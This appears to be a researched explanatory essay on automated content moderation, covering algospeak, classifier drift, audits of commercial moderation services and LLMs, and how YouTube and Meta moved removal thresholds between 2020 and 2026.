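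Reclaimed slurs are harder for classifiers because the word is the same and only the speaker and the purpose differ. Some members of a group may use a slur for it affectionately, while others still find it hurtful. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), written by members of communities that have reclaimed the slurs it studies, concludes that automated moderation does not capture these differences within communities. If members disagree about the same sentence, no threshold can suit them all. The same difficulty arises when someone quotes an insult to report it or argue with it.

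If a harmless post scores above the upper threshold, its writer has to appeal the removal or reword the post.

### Algospeak

Many users change their words to stop moderation software from removing their posts or showing them to fewer people. The substitutes are called *algospeak*. The Washington Post's *Internet ‘algospeak’ is changing our language in real time* (2022) lists "unalive" for "dead" or "kill", which young people used to talk frankly about suicide. It also lists "le dollar bean" for "lesbian". Users had written "Le$bian" to get past the filter, and TikTok's text-to-speech feature read the dollar sign aloud.

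These codes don't last. Some users told The Washington Post that they believed platforms had begun to flag "seggs", a replacement for "sex". Their belief is hard to check, since users mostly infer what a filter does from how many views their posts get. Some creators share lists of hundreds of suspect words, some of which may never have affected a post.

People who want to cause harm use the same method. Anti-vaccine groups on Facebook renamed themselves "dance party" or "dinner party", and their allies on Instagram called vaccinated people "swimmers". Researchers at Georgia Tech found that spellings in pro-anorexia communities became more complex over time.

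When a platform adds a code word to its filter, it can also flag harmless posts. Sex workers on TikTok call themselves "accountants", so a filter that flagged the word would also flag actual accountants. A filter for "unalive" might catch people encouraging suicide, but also people asking for help. Being flagged would then give both groups a reason to find another word.

### German comments before and during the pandemic

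It is hard to measure how fast a classifier becomes outdated on a platform, because nobody labels the posts that it misses. But at the German newspaper that gave Justen and colleagues their data, staff read every comment before deciding whether to publish it, so all 256,173 comments from November 2018 to June 2020 had a label. Staff rejected 6.6% of them.

The researchers trained two classifiers on equal amounts of data and tested both on comments from November 2019 onwards. One was trained only on earlier comments, and the other on a sample from the whole period, with about a third of the sample coming from the same months as the test comments. They measured performance with F1, the harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity, which ranges from 0 to 1.

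Overall, the first classifier had an F1 of 0.590 and the second 0.632. The gap grew suddenly, from an average of 0.036 between November and February to 0.097 between March and June. "Corona" appears 123 times in the comments from January and February and 3,019 times in those from March and April. The first classifier's training data contained neither that word nor "lockdown" nor *Maskenpflicht* (the requirement to wear a mask).

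| | November 2019 | January 2020 | March 2020 | June 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, trained on earlier comments only | 0.655 | 0.641 | 0.525 | 0.473 |
| F1, trained on the whole period | 0.693 | 0.651 | 0.642 | 0.572 |

By June, the second classifier's F1 had fallen two-thirds as much as the first's. New vocabulary that the first classifier had missed therefore doesn't explain the whole decline. Most of the second classifier's training data was also old by then. F1 depends on how many comments in a given month are abusive, so the gap between the two classifiers in the same month is better evidence than either one's decline.

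In another test, Justen and colleagues trained a classifier on each four-month block of comments and tried it on the others. F1 fell by up to 0.31 on later comments but little or not at all on earlier ones. They suggest this is because news stories build on older ones, so recent comments still contain much of the old vocabulary. If that's right, a newspaper that can label only some comments should label new ones.

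They also cite an Italian study in which the F1 scores of two models trained on tweets from 2015 to 2017 fell by 0.227 and 0.284 over six months of test data from late 2018 and early 2019.

All of these were research models, and the newspaper did not rely on the German ones. The researchers also discarded most of the acceptable comments to balance the two classes. With only 6.6% of comments abusive, a much larger share of the flags would have been wrong.

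### Which changes in language do the damage?

Researchers often test a classifier on a random part of their data. The test posts then come from the same weeks as the training posts and discuss the same events. *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Jin, Mu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much this inflates the results by comparing random and chronological splits of five datasets. In the chronological splits, research models were trained on the oldest 70% of posts and tested on the newest 15%. The table shows the results of the best model for each dataset.

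| Dataset | Time covered | F1, random | F1, chronological | Abuse caught, random | Abuse caught, chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English tweets, sexism and racism | 33 months | 0.876 | 0.747 | 84% | 40% |
| Italian tweets, hate against minorities | 26 months | 0.749 | 0.651 | 50% | 31% |
| Spanish tweets, hate speech | 10 months | 0.734 | 0.727 | 55% | 42% |
| English tweets, general abuse | 10 days | 0.921 | 0.914 | 84% | 77% |
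| Chinese posts on Weibo, sexism | 8 years | 0.775 | 0.768 | 64% | 75% |

F1 here is an average over abusive and harmless posts, so it can hide a loss of sensitivity. In the Spanish data, F1 hardly changed, but the model caught 42% of the hate speech instead of 55%.

On the first dataset, the model flagged far fewer posts. It caught less than half as much abuse, while its specificity rose from 92% to 97%. On a platform where one post in 100 is abusive, that change would cut the escalation rate from 9% to 3%, reducing reviewers' work by two-thirds, and raise PPV from 9% to 14%. In the invented hospital, PPV fell when the model began to miss more patients, but here a manager who watched PPV would think the classifier had improved.

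Changes of topic caused most of the decline in the model's performance. Many of the later abusive tweets in that dataset were about contestants on *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian cooking programme. The people who labelled the tweets knew that Kat was a woman on the show, but the model's training data had not included her name in that context. The model tended to miss abuse that mentioned only the contestants' names, so users could escape detection without inventing coded language. It did better when the tweet also contained a word such as "girls".

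Part of this drop probably arose because the researchers built the dataset by searching for tweets about the programme, which made one topic unusually prominent. *Lost in Moderation* also cites a finding that one author wrote 70% of the sexist tweets in the dataset and another wrote 90% of the racist ones. A random split can put one person's tweets in both the training and the test data, so some of the apparent decline may come from testing the classifier on writers who weren't in its training data.

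Classifiers' F1 hardly declined on the Chinese dataset, even though it covers eight years. Its creators had searched for general terms such as "feminism" rather than for events, and sexism was the only kind of abuse they included. The passage of time evidently matters less than how much the subject of the abuse changes.

Jin and colleagues tried removing topic words from the first dataset, hoping the model would rely on more durable signs of abuse. The most thorough version narrowed the F1 gap between the random split and later tweets from 12.9 points to 9.7, but mainly because the model did worse on the random split. Its F1 on later tweets also fell, from 0.747 to 0.721. A gentler version raised that score only to 0.750. The study examined only topic changes, so it doesn't show how much new slang or deliberate codes would reduce performance by comparison.

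### Audits of services in use

Customers can rent a moderation classifier without knowing what data it was trained on. *Lost in Moderation* audited five commercial services with about five million queries between March and August 2024. It tested how they handled hate without slurs, which is usually how a classifier processes a hateful post with a new code word. The audit did not track the services over time.

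The table compares short posts with explicit hate, from HateXplain, with implicit hate from ToxiGen, a partly machine-written dataset full of stereotypes and insinuations.

| Service | Explicit: harmless posts flagged | Explicit: hate missed | Implicit: harmless posts flagged | Implicit: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 44% | 20% | 7% | 52% |
| Google | 77% | 4% | 39% | 36% |
| Microsoft | 61% | 10% | 16% | 64% |
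| OpenAI | 41% | 9% | 6% | 33% or 54% |
| Perspective | 42% | 21% | 1% | 75% |

The paper reports that OpenAI's service missed 33% of implicit hate, but the 70% accuracy it reports for that service, on a dataset that is half hate, implies about 54%. Either way, every service missed far more hate when it was implicit, and wrongly flagged far more harmless posts when the dataset was full of explicit language.

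Perspective, a service from a Google subsidiary, missed 75% of the implicit hate, although its AUROC on those sentences was 0.83. A site could catch more of it by lowering the threshold. Microsoft's service had an AUROC of only 0.67, so lowering its threshold would flag many more harmless posts for each hateful one.

Words for minority groups pushed harmless posts over the threshold. When the researchers replaced the name of a majority group with that of a minority and changed nothing else in the sentence, scores usually rose, most consistently for words describing LGBTQ people. In a ToxiGen sample of 400 sentences about Jewish people, half of them harmless, Google's service flagged 385, so at least 185 of the flags were wrong.

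The live-video site Twitch has a tool, AutoMod, that holds suspect chat messages until a moderator reviews them. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong et al., 2025) tested AutoMod on private channels from December 2024 to January 2025, using more than 107,000 comments from four datasets. At its strictest setting, AutoMod flagged 22% of the hateful comments. On the two datasets of implicit hate, it flagged 6% and 7%.

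The researchers then replaced the names of groups with slurs in 110 hateful messages that AutoMod had let through, and AutoMod caught all of them. They also disguised 50 offensive phrases with changes such as extra spaces and altered spellings. For some kinds of disguise, the share caught fell from 100% to 4%. AutoMod recognised most disguises of a few notorious slurs, perhaps because Twitch had seen people try them before.

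Among the settings that turn AutoMod's filter on, the strictest improved performance by only about 1%. Shukla and colleagues also had a language model write harmless sentences containing sensitive words, for purposes Twitch's rules allow, such as educating or encouraging people. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these at a moderate setting and 98.5% at the strictest. A streamer who turned the filter up in response to a wave of coded abuse would mostly block messages from people discussing the abuse.

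Both audits used isolated sentences from public datasets, and about half of the sentences in the commercial audit were hateful, so the figures don't measure error rates in ordinary chat. But the audits tested the systems that customers were using.

### Can large language models keep up?

A large language model is trained on far more text than an ordinary classifier and can be given a platform's rules as instructions. Shukla and colleagues gave Twitch's guidelines to seven openly available models, which caught between 72% and 86% of the hate in their comparison, while AutoMod caught 24%. The models also had a higher F1, a score that accounts for false positives, so they weren't just flagging everything.

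They still make mistakes, often of the opposite kind. Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 models, including research classifiers, GPT-4o, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective, on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o had the best results overall, but its F1 score for hateful posts fell from 0.76 on posts from 2017 to 0.60 on posts from 2022, even though its training data ran to October 2023 and should have covered the newer language.

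The paper attributes such declines to changing language, but the mix of posts changed as well. Some models labelled almost nothing as hateful, and from their scores it follows that about half of the 2017 posts were hateful, compared with about 30% of those from 2022. When hate becomes rarer, F1 for hateful posts falls even if a model is as good as before. The two F1 scores for each year, one for hateful and one for harmless posts, are enough to work back to the error rates:

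| | Hate caught, 2017 | Hate caught, 2022 | Harmless posts flagged, 2017 | Harmless posts flagged, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80% | 80% | 30% | 36% |
| Perspective | 35% | 34% | 7% | 8% |

GPT-4o caught the same share of hate in both years and raised slightly more false alarms. A research model called mT0-large, which the paper uses as its example of a decline, caught just under half of the hate in both years. The 2017 figures are consistent with a sample of only 120 posts, so the comparison could miss a real change of several percentage points. Still, the study is weak evidence that new language made these three models miss more hate.

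Wider training also seems, from the table, to have shifted errors from missing hateful posts towards flagging harmless ones, as well as reducing them. On a site where one post in 100 is hateful, every 10,000 posts would include 100 hateful ones. At its 2022 rates, GPT-4o would catch 80 of them and flag about 3,600 harmless posts, while Perspective would catch 34 and flag about 800. Some of that difference may come from the cut-off applied to Perspective's scores, which a customer could lower. The researchers asked GPT-4o only for a label, so a platform using it that way could adjust only the wording of its instructions.

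A second experiment tested new words directly. Di Bonaventura and colleagues used 341 pairs of sentences that meant the same thing, but one sentence in each pair contained a recently coined word such as "doomscrolling". A model that understood the word should give both sentences the same label. GPT-4o changed its label for 9.4% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 for 14.9% and Perspective for 2.9%. Larger models weren't always more consistent. One research model changed its label for 4% of the pairs, and a larger version of it for 14%. OpenAI's moderation service never changed its label, but only because it gave every sentence the same one.

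Extra training on difficult examples didn't reliably help either. One classifier went through four rounds of training on sentences that people had written to fool it. The version from the first round did better on both tests than any later version. The later versions may have become better at spotting deliberate tricks but worse at classifying ordinary posts.

Jin and colleagues had found something similar in an earlier language model, OpenAssistant. It did no worse on later tweets than on a random sample, perhaps because it was built years after people wrote the tweets. But on the ten-day set of English tweets its F1 was 0.708, compared with 0.914 for a classifier trained for the task, so its score had less room to fall.

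Buyers can't use the standard benchmarks to choose a model that copes with change. Di Bonaventura and colleagues compared how the models ranked on four fixed hate-speech benchmarks with how they ranked on the paper's two tests of changing language. Most of the correlations between the rankings were slightly negative, but there were too few models to distinguish any of them from zero.

### Teenagers' language

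Young people coin many of the new words, but adults label most of the training data. Fillies and Paschke (2025), in *Youth language and emerging slurs*, tested three research classifiers and one commercial one on slurs emerging among teenagers. They found that this language affected the classifiers' performance, and then trained a classifier on it.

The study tested for two problems that could make a classifier seem better than it was. A classifier might learn new slurs but forget old ones, so the study used separate tests for emerging and established slurs. A third set of tests checked whether the classifier had overfitted by memorising its training examples. A classifier that passes all three must still learn new slurs as they appear. The study covers only slurs, so it leaves out codes made from ordinary words.

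*Understanding Gen Alpha Digital Language* tested GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3 on 100 recent expressions from games, social media and videos. Gen Alpha means children born since about 2010. The models did not understand some of the expressions that young people used to mask harassment or manipulation. A hundred expressions is a small sample, and newer models may know these ones but could still miss expressions that children have invented since.

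Teenagers can also disagree with adults about what is harmful even when both understand the words. *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!* (2025) points out that the usual toxicity datasets do not record young people's judgements. A model could match adults' labels perfectly and still miss posts that a 14-year-old finds hurtful. Adding more slang to the training data wouldn't correct that, because the labels would still come from adults.

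### Christchurch: new footage instead of new words

On 15 March 2019, a gunman attacked worshippers at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, killing 51 people, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. Five days later, Facebook said that its automatic detection systems had not caught the video because they needed large amounts of training footage of a given kind, and such attacks were too rare to provide it.

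The company also explained why it didn't just make the system more sensitive. Real shootings filmed from the attacker's point of view look like video games, and people stream thousands of hours of video games. If the software flagged those streams, reviewers might miss the one real attack among them.

Fewer than 200 people watched the broadcast live, and according to Facebook none of them reported it while it was running. The first report arrived 29 minutes after the video began, 12 minutes after it had ended. Facebook had a faster review process for live videos, but only for reports of possible suicide. The user had chosen a different reason, so the report got a lower priority. Facebook said it would reconsider which kinds of report should get faster review.

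Once Facebook had the original video, it could recognise and block matching uploads, but people cropped it or filmed it off a screen, much as others respell a banned word. Facebook removed 1.5 million copies in the first 24 hours. It blocked 1.2 million of those during upload, and the other 300,000 or so got onto the site before it removed them. It found more than 800 visually distinct versions and began to match the soundtrack as well as the picture.

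That September, Facebook said it was working with police and government officials in Britain and the United States to obtain footage from cameras worn during firearms training. The recordings would give the classifier realistic examples of shootings from the shooter's point of view and help it distinguish real shootings from those in films and games.

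## Thresholds that platforms moved on purpose, 2020 to 2026

After the Christchurch attack, Facebook explained that a more sensitive filter for live video could overwhelm its reviewers with false alarms. A year later, in March 2020, Facebook and YouTube sent their reviewers home because of Covid-19 and had to decide what to do with posts that software had flagged but nobody could check. Meta lowered its thresholds in 2023, during the war between Israel and Hamas, and raised them in 2025. It has since given much of its reviewers' work to large language models.

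### YouTube removes videos without review

YouTube's software normally flags suspect videos, and a person decides whether each one breaks the rules. Reviewers clear millions of flagged videos every quarter, as YouTube explained in *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). With fewer reviewers during the pandemic, the company chose to let the software remove videos by itself, accepting that more would be removed by mistake. The alternative was to remove only as much as the remaining staff could check, which would have left more harmful videos online.

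YouTube did not publish a threshold, but taking people out of the process has much the same effect as lowering the upper threshold, because the software can now remove a video at a score that used to send it to a reviewer. For violent extremism and child safety, YouTube accepted even lower accuracy, and removals more than tripled. The removed videos included harmless dares and challenges that the software misclassified as dangerous to children.

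The removal figures below come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, and the appeal figures come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
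| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstated videos as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

In the second quarter, YouTube removed 5.8 million more videos than in the first and reinstated 120,000 more. If the videos it would have removed anyway were reinstated at the first quarter's rate, about 2% of the additional ones were reinstated on appeal, nearly three times that rate. One would expect this from a lower threshold, because the additional videos it catches are those the software scored as less likely to break the rules.

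Wrongful removals must have exceeded 161,000, because creators appealed fewer than 3% of removals. The total was probably far below half of the 11.4 million, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal. YouTube also mostly stopped issuing strikes, which are penalties that accumulate against a channel, when software removed a video without human review. This spared creators some of the consequences of mistakes but gave them less reason to appeal, so the count of successful appeals may understate the increase in errors.

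Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief product officer, said that 44% of the removed videos had no views and more than 70% had fewer than ten, according to the Taiwan FactCheck Center's *AI執法過當 YouTube擬重增人工審查比重* (2020). Removing videos that early stops harmful ones from spreading, but it also deprives the creators of harmless ones of nearly their whole audience. By late September, the Financial Times was reporting that YouTube had gone back to human moderators.

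### What Facebook's reviewers had been doing

Facebook also relied more on software, but for some kinds of post it had no good substitute for people. Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, names posts involving suicide, self-injury and the sexual exploitation of children. Reviewers' decisions on such posts also help software find identical or nearly identical copies, so losing a reviewer can reduce automatic removals as well as human decisions.

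The table shows how many posts the company acted on, usually by removing them or covering them with a warning. The figures come from Rosen, Gizmodo and Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (2020). Dashes mark quarters with no figure in these sources.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 | July to September 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-injury, Facebook | 1.7 million | 911,000 | – |
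| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | – | 277,400 | 1.3 million |
| Child nudity and exploitation, Instagram | about 1 million | 481,000 | 1.0 million |
| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | – |
| Hate speech, Instagram | 808,900 | 3.2 million | 6.5 million |

In a single quarter, Facebook's action on suicide and self-injury content nearly halved while its action on hate speech more than doubled. Rosen attributes the drop to the shortage of reviewers and the rise to better software, which Facebook had extended to more languages. Anyone who looked only at the total would have thought enforcement was improving.

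Gizmodo also reports 5 million actions for suicide and self-injury in the last quarter of 2019. Most of the fall from that figure to 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020 must have had a cause other than the loss of reviewers, who were still at work in January and February. At the earlier pace, those two months would have produced 3.3 million actions. The later fall to 911,000 is better evidence of the effect of losing reviewers, although Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* lists suicide and self-injury among the 2020 figures that the company later revised.

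Instagram's count for suicide and self-injury rose almost fivefold in the third quarter. Facebook had brought many reviewers back online by August, so their return probably explains part of the recovery.

Rosen says that Facebook prioritized the most harmful posts within each category. That may well have limited the damage, but a count of actions can't confirm it. Because it was short of people, the company also could not always offer appeals, and it could not measure the prevalence of nudity or violent content that quarter. Facebook would normally have learned about mistakes from both. YouTube at least had a rising number of successful appeals as evidence of its mistakes.

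### From 80% to 40% to 25%

On 7 October 2023, a Hamas-led attack on Israel killed an estimated 1,200 people, and Israel began a military campaign in Gaza. Hateful comments surged on Instagram. *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (Schechner et al., Wall Street Journal, 2023) reported that Meta's managers turned up the automatic filters in the region. Hateful comments kept appearing, especially from the Palestinian territories, so managers turned the filters up again, but only there.

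Meta normally hides a comment as hateful when its software is 80% certain that the comment breaks the rules. During the Israel-Gaza war, the company cut that threshold to 40% across much of the Middle East and then to 25% for the Palestinian territories, according to internal documents seen by the Wall Street Journal. The US senator Elizabeth Warren cited the Journal's figures in a December 2023 letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* also took them from the Journal. Meta's Oversight Board later confirmed that the company had lowered thresholds during the war, but gave no numbers.

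If the scores were calibrated, comments scoring exactly 80% would include one harmless comment for every four that broke the rules, while those scoring exactly 25% would include three harmless comments for every one that broke the rules. By lowering the threshold from 80% to 25%, Meta would have gone from accepting 0.25 harmless comments hidden per rule-breaking comment at the threshold to accepting 3, a twelvefold increase.

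But a war can also change what a score means. Suppose rule-breaking comments become six times as common relative to harmless ones, while each kind looks the same to the software as before. Among comments scoring 40%, there used to be two bad ones for every three harmless ones. Now there are twelve for every three, or four to one, which is what a score of 80% meant in peacetime. A threshold of 40% would then be no looser than the old threshold of 80%. The same would be true of a 25% threshold if the increase were twelvefold.

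Meta's defence is similar. According to Ynetnews, a spokesperson told the Wall Street Journal that more comments from Palestinians broke the rules, so the company needed a lower threshold there to get the same results as elsewhere. Ynetnews also mentions a five- to tenfold increase in comments in Israel, Lebanon and the Palestinian territories, but does not make clear how many broke the rules. Nobody outside the company can therefore check whether the increase was large enough to justify the lower threshold.

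The calculation also assumes that harmless comments look the same in wartime. That is doubtful, because people whose relatives are being killed write about killing. Schechner and colleagues add that Meta's tools had trouble with the Palestinian dialect of Arabic, so some of those comments probably got high scores by mistake. Even if the lower threshold equalised how much abuse remained visible, a harmless comment scoring 30% would have disappeared if a Palestinian in the territories had written it but stayed up if an Israeli had. Some Meta employees objected on an internal forum that this contradicted the company's promise to treat everyone equally.

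### Two removals before the Oversight Board

The Oversight Board is an independent body that reviews some of Meta's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. In two decisions about the war, published in December 2023, it reported that Meta had lowered its thresholds for removing posts under its rules on graphic violence, hate speech, incitement and bullying. The change applied to content from Israel and Gaza in every language. These thresholds governed the removal of posts, while the Wall Street Journal's figures concern hidden comments, so the percentages may not have been the same.

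The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* concerns an Instagram video showing dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near the hospital in Gaza City. Meta's software removed the video for graphic violence and then rejected the user's appeal, both times based on a classifier score. No person looked at the video at either stage. After the Board took up the case, Meta concluded that it should have left the video up behind a warning screen.

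The Board says the lower threshold may have made the problem worse. That's possible, but this case is weak evidence for it. Meta told the Board that the software had rejected the appeal because its classifiers had "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rules. A video with such a high score might have come down under the old threshold too. The automated appeal is a clearer problem, because consulting a classifier again is unlikely to correct a wrong score, and when software rejects an appeal, the company's statistics won't record a mistake.

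Meta's policy allows graphic images that condemn violence or raise awareness of it. But the Board found that the automated systems did not seem able to put a warning screen on such videos instead of removing them, a problem that no change in threshold could have solved.

The Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel* concerns a video of a woman begging her kidnappers not to kill her as they drive her away on a motorbike. Meta had added the video to a bank of banned footage, and software removed a copy from Facebook. The removal followed the rules at the time, which banned any footage of the moment of attack on visible victims. But the reasons for sharing the video changed within days, as families began using such footage to campaign for the hostages' release and news organisations used it to report on the attack. This was an unusually pure concept shift, because the video's meaning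 changed while the video itself stayed the same.

Meta noticed the change and made an exception, but was slow to apply it. From about 20 October it allowed the footage only from accounts on a list that guarantees extra human review, partly because it was unsure how many reviewers it would have. It extended the exception to everyone on 16 November and announced it on 5 December. The Board accepted a staged introduction in principle, but said Meta should have moved faster.

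The Board accepted that a crisis can justify temporary restrictions. It also credited Meta with withholding strikes when its software removed copies of banned footage. But the thresholds were still below their old level on 11 December, more than two months after the attack, and neither decision mentions a date for restoring them. The Board concluded that the lower thresholds had made Meta less likely to miss harmful posts and more likely to remove harmless ones. This follows from how thresholds work, but finding out how many harmless posts Meta removed would require the number of automated removals and the share that human reviewers later reversed. In an earlier case, the Board had asked Meta to publish these figures, and it again urged the company to make progress.

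### Arabic and Hebrew

Meta already had reason to think that its software treated the two languages differently. In May 2021, during an earlier round of violence, users complained that the company was removing Palestinian posts. On the Oversight Board's recommendation, Meta commissioned the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) to review whether it moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias. BSR reported in September 2022 that Meta's actions appeared to have harmed Palestinian users' freedom of expression and their ability to share what was happening to them. It identified unintentional bias that arose from Meta's policies and practices combined with outside events.

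Schechner and colleagues report that Meta's classifiers struggled with Palestinian Arabic and in some cases had too little Hebrew data to work well. The Columbia Journalism Review reported during the war that Meta had recently added Hebrew classifiers to catch anti-Arab hate speech. 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights group, thought they were "not very effective".

Lowering the threshold for both languages would not have made these classifiers equally strict. A classifier that misreads a dialect may give high scores to harmless comments, and a lower threshold then hides more of them. A classifier with too little training data may score hateful comments as low as harmless ones, so lowering the threshold catches few more hateful comments unless it is set very low. Epic's sepsis scores posed the same problem, since a single threshold would have produced extra alerts in Atlanta and missed patients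 in Michigan.

Human Rights Watch's *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023) draws on complaints from the first weeks of the war. The organisation asked people in English, Arabic and Hebrew to send examples of censorship of views on any side, and checked what they sent. Of the 1,050 cases it accepted, 1,049 involved peaceful support for Palestinians and one involved support for Israel. In more than 300 cases, the user could not appeal.

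Human Rights Watch says this split may not reflect how censorship was distributed overall, because it depends on who heard about the request and chose to answer. The cases are also a poor measure of the effect of the regional thresholds. They came from more than 60 countries and nearly all were in English, so many must have had other causes. As well as automation, Human Rights Watch blames requests from governments, unclear exceptions for news and Meta's ban on praising groups it considers dangerous.

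Meta told the organisation that its temporary measures could have unintended effects, "like inadvertently limiting harmless or even helpful content", and that it could not always review everything during a conflict. The number of people affected is unknown. PBS reports that daily appeals to the Oversight Board about the Middle East and North Africa almost tripled in the weeks after 7 October, but people were also posting far more about the region.

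### Meta raises its thresholds

In January 2025 Meta went in the opposite direction and said it would allow more speech and make fewer mistakes. It would still search for illegal content and severe violations, but rely more on users' reports for less serious violations. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) states that the company raised the thresholds of its automated systems, required several layers of review before some removals, gave some classifiers more information and switched off systems that made too many mistakes.

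Meta had good reason to act, because in December 2024 it was removing millions of posts a day and estimated that one or two in every ten removals were mistakes. By the end of March 2025 it had halved the number of mistakes in the United States. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) later put the reduction at more than 75%. Users also appealed less often, and Meta restored fewer posts. Critics of Meta's conduct in the Gaza war had been asking for fewer wrongful removals, although they had not asked it to do less about hate.

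Social Media Today, a trade publication, objected that a company that removes less will naturally make fewer mistakes. That is true of the number of mistakes, which is the number of removals multiplied by the share that are wrong. Readers need to know that share to tell whether the decisions got better.

Meta first published worldwide figures for precision, its name for PPV, in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Precision was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was still wrong. In December 2024 it had been one or two in ten, so the share of mistakes had at best halved and may hardly have changed. If the American figures were similar, better decisions could at most have halved the number of mistakes, and for a 75% reduction Meta must also have removed less than half as much as before. The comparison is loose, because it mixes American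 and worldwide figures from different quarters, but much of the improvement probably came from removing less.

Removing less is a legitimate way to avoid mistaken removals, but the harm depends on what stays up, which precision doesn't measure. A platform that removed only the most obvious nudity would have nearly perfect precision, however much other nudity it left up.

### What stayed on the platform

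Meta estimates prevalence from a random sample of views, so the measure includes content that the software misses. In 2025 and 2026 the company reported that prevalence was steady for most kinds of content. The main exception was violent and graphic content on Facebook.

| Quarter | Share of Facebook views with violent or graphic content | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
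| January to March 2025 | about 0.09% | people shared more of it, and Meta was trying to reduce mistakes |
| April to June 2025 | increased | changes made to reduce mistakes |
| July to September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | largely new training and procedures for reviewers, which changed how they labelled samples |
| October to December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | adjustments to detection software |
| April to June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | events in the real world |

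The last two rows come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Reported prevalence tripled in a year and a half, but we can't attribute the whole increase to higher thresholds because Meta also changed its measurements during that time. Even before the policy change, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributed a rise in violent content to better training for the people who label the samples.

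The evidence about the threshold is strongest for the first half of 2025, when Meta says its effort to reduce mistakes raised the prevalence of violent content. Meta gave this effort as one cause of the increase in the first quarter and as the only cause in the second. The first-quarter increase was about 2.5 views in every 10,000, which meant people saw violent content nearly 40% more often. It was still small enough in absolute terms for Meta to call prevalence "largely unchanged" across most problem areas. Meta then improved its enforcement guidance and adjusted its detection software, and the prevalence of violent content fell in the last quarter of 2025. The company seems to have loosened enforcement on violent content too much and then partly corrected this.

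Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter of 2025. Meta attributed this to a spike in March, and said a further rise that autumn was largely due to the new labelling. Social Media Today concludes from a 20% drop in Meta's proactive detection of bullying that users were seeing more of it, but the drop alone doesn't prove that. Meta had announced that it would wait for users to report less serious violations, so its software was bound to find a smaller share of them first. But someone has to see a post before reporting it, and with bullying that person may be the victim.

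Meta did not list hate speech among the exceptions in any of these reports, which implies that its prevalence was roughly stable. However, Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* notes that Meta had relaxed its rules on hate speech in early 2025. Prevalence counts only views of posts that break the current rules. If a company permits an insult that it used to ban, people can see that insult more often while prevalence stays flat or even falls.

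The Center for Countering Digital Hate, an American campaign group, found a much larger change. It reported that threats and hate speech had risen fourfold since Meta reduced its automated filtering, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. The group attributed the increase to Meta's more permissive rules and to greater exposure to political content. Either could increase hateful posts without any change in thresholds, so the fourfold figure doesn't measure the effect of the thresholds. It may also be consistent with Meta's figures, because the group may count posts that Meta now allows.

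Quarterly averages can also hide short failures. In late 2025 a bug at Meta more than doubled the number of false positives for what the company called "a very brief period", although Meta's rate of mistakes was otherwise steady. The company did not say how long this lasted or how many posts it removed by mistake.

### Language models take over the review queue

The higher thresholds left more decisions to people, at least where Meta now required extra layers of review. But Meta was also looking for ways to use fewer reviewers. In May 2025 it said it was using large language models to take posts out of the review queue when the models were highly confident that the posts broke no rules. This added a new threshold for posts that would previously have gone to reviewers, so software could now clear suspect posts as well as remove them.

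This should let reviewers spend their time on posts that are more likely to be harmful. But if the language model clears a harmful post by mistake, the post stays up without a reviewer seeing it. There is no appeal because Meta took nothing down, though a user may still report the post.

In December 2025 Meta announced that it would move to more advanced models over the next few years and keep people for the most sensitive and difficult cases. The change came faster than the announcement suggested, and by June 2026 language models had taken over about half of the review requests that used to go to people, according to a Financial Times report summarised in 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026). Meta expected to save billions of dollars a year.

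Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) reports that Meta confirmed the 50% figure and expected it to grow by the end of the year. The headline overstates the plan. According to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), the 90% refers to the review workload for certain kinds of content, not to the share of reviewers Meta will dismiss.

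Meta's figures for the first half of 2026 show no general decline in accuracy. Precision averaged about 91% on Facebook. On Instagram it averaged about 92%, up from just over 87% the previous autumn. Nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08%, and Meta credits language models with closing gaps in enforcement. If Meta is right, the models found more violations without increasing the share of removals that were wrong, which changing a threshold usually can't do.

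In November, some Meta employees gave the Guardian a very different account of the change, which Harrison Dupré (2026) summarises in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. They said that some teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half of their former size and others had disappeared. They also said that the AI systems often missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and removed posts that should have stayed up. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations.

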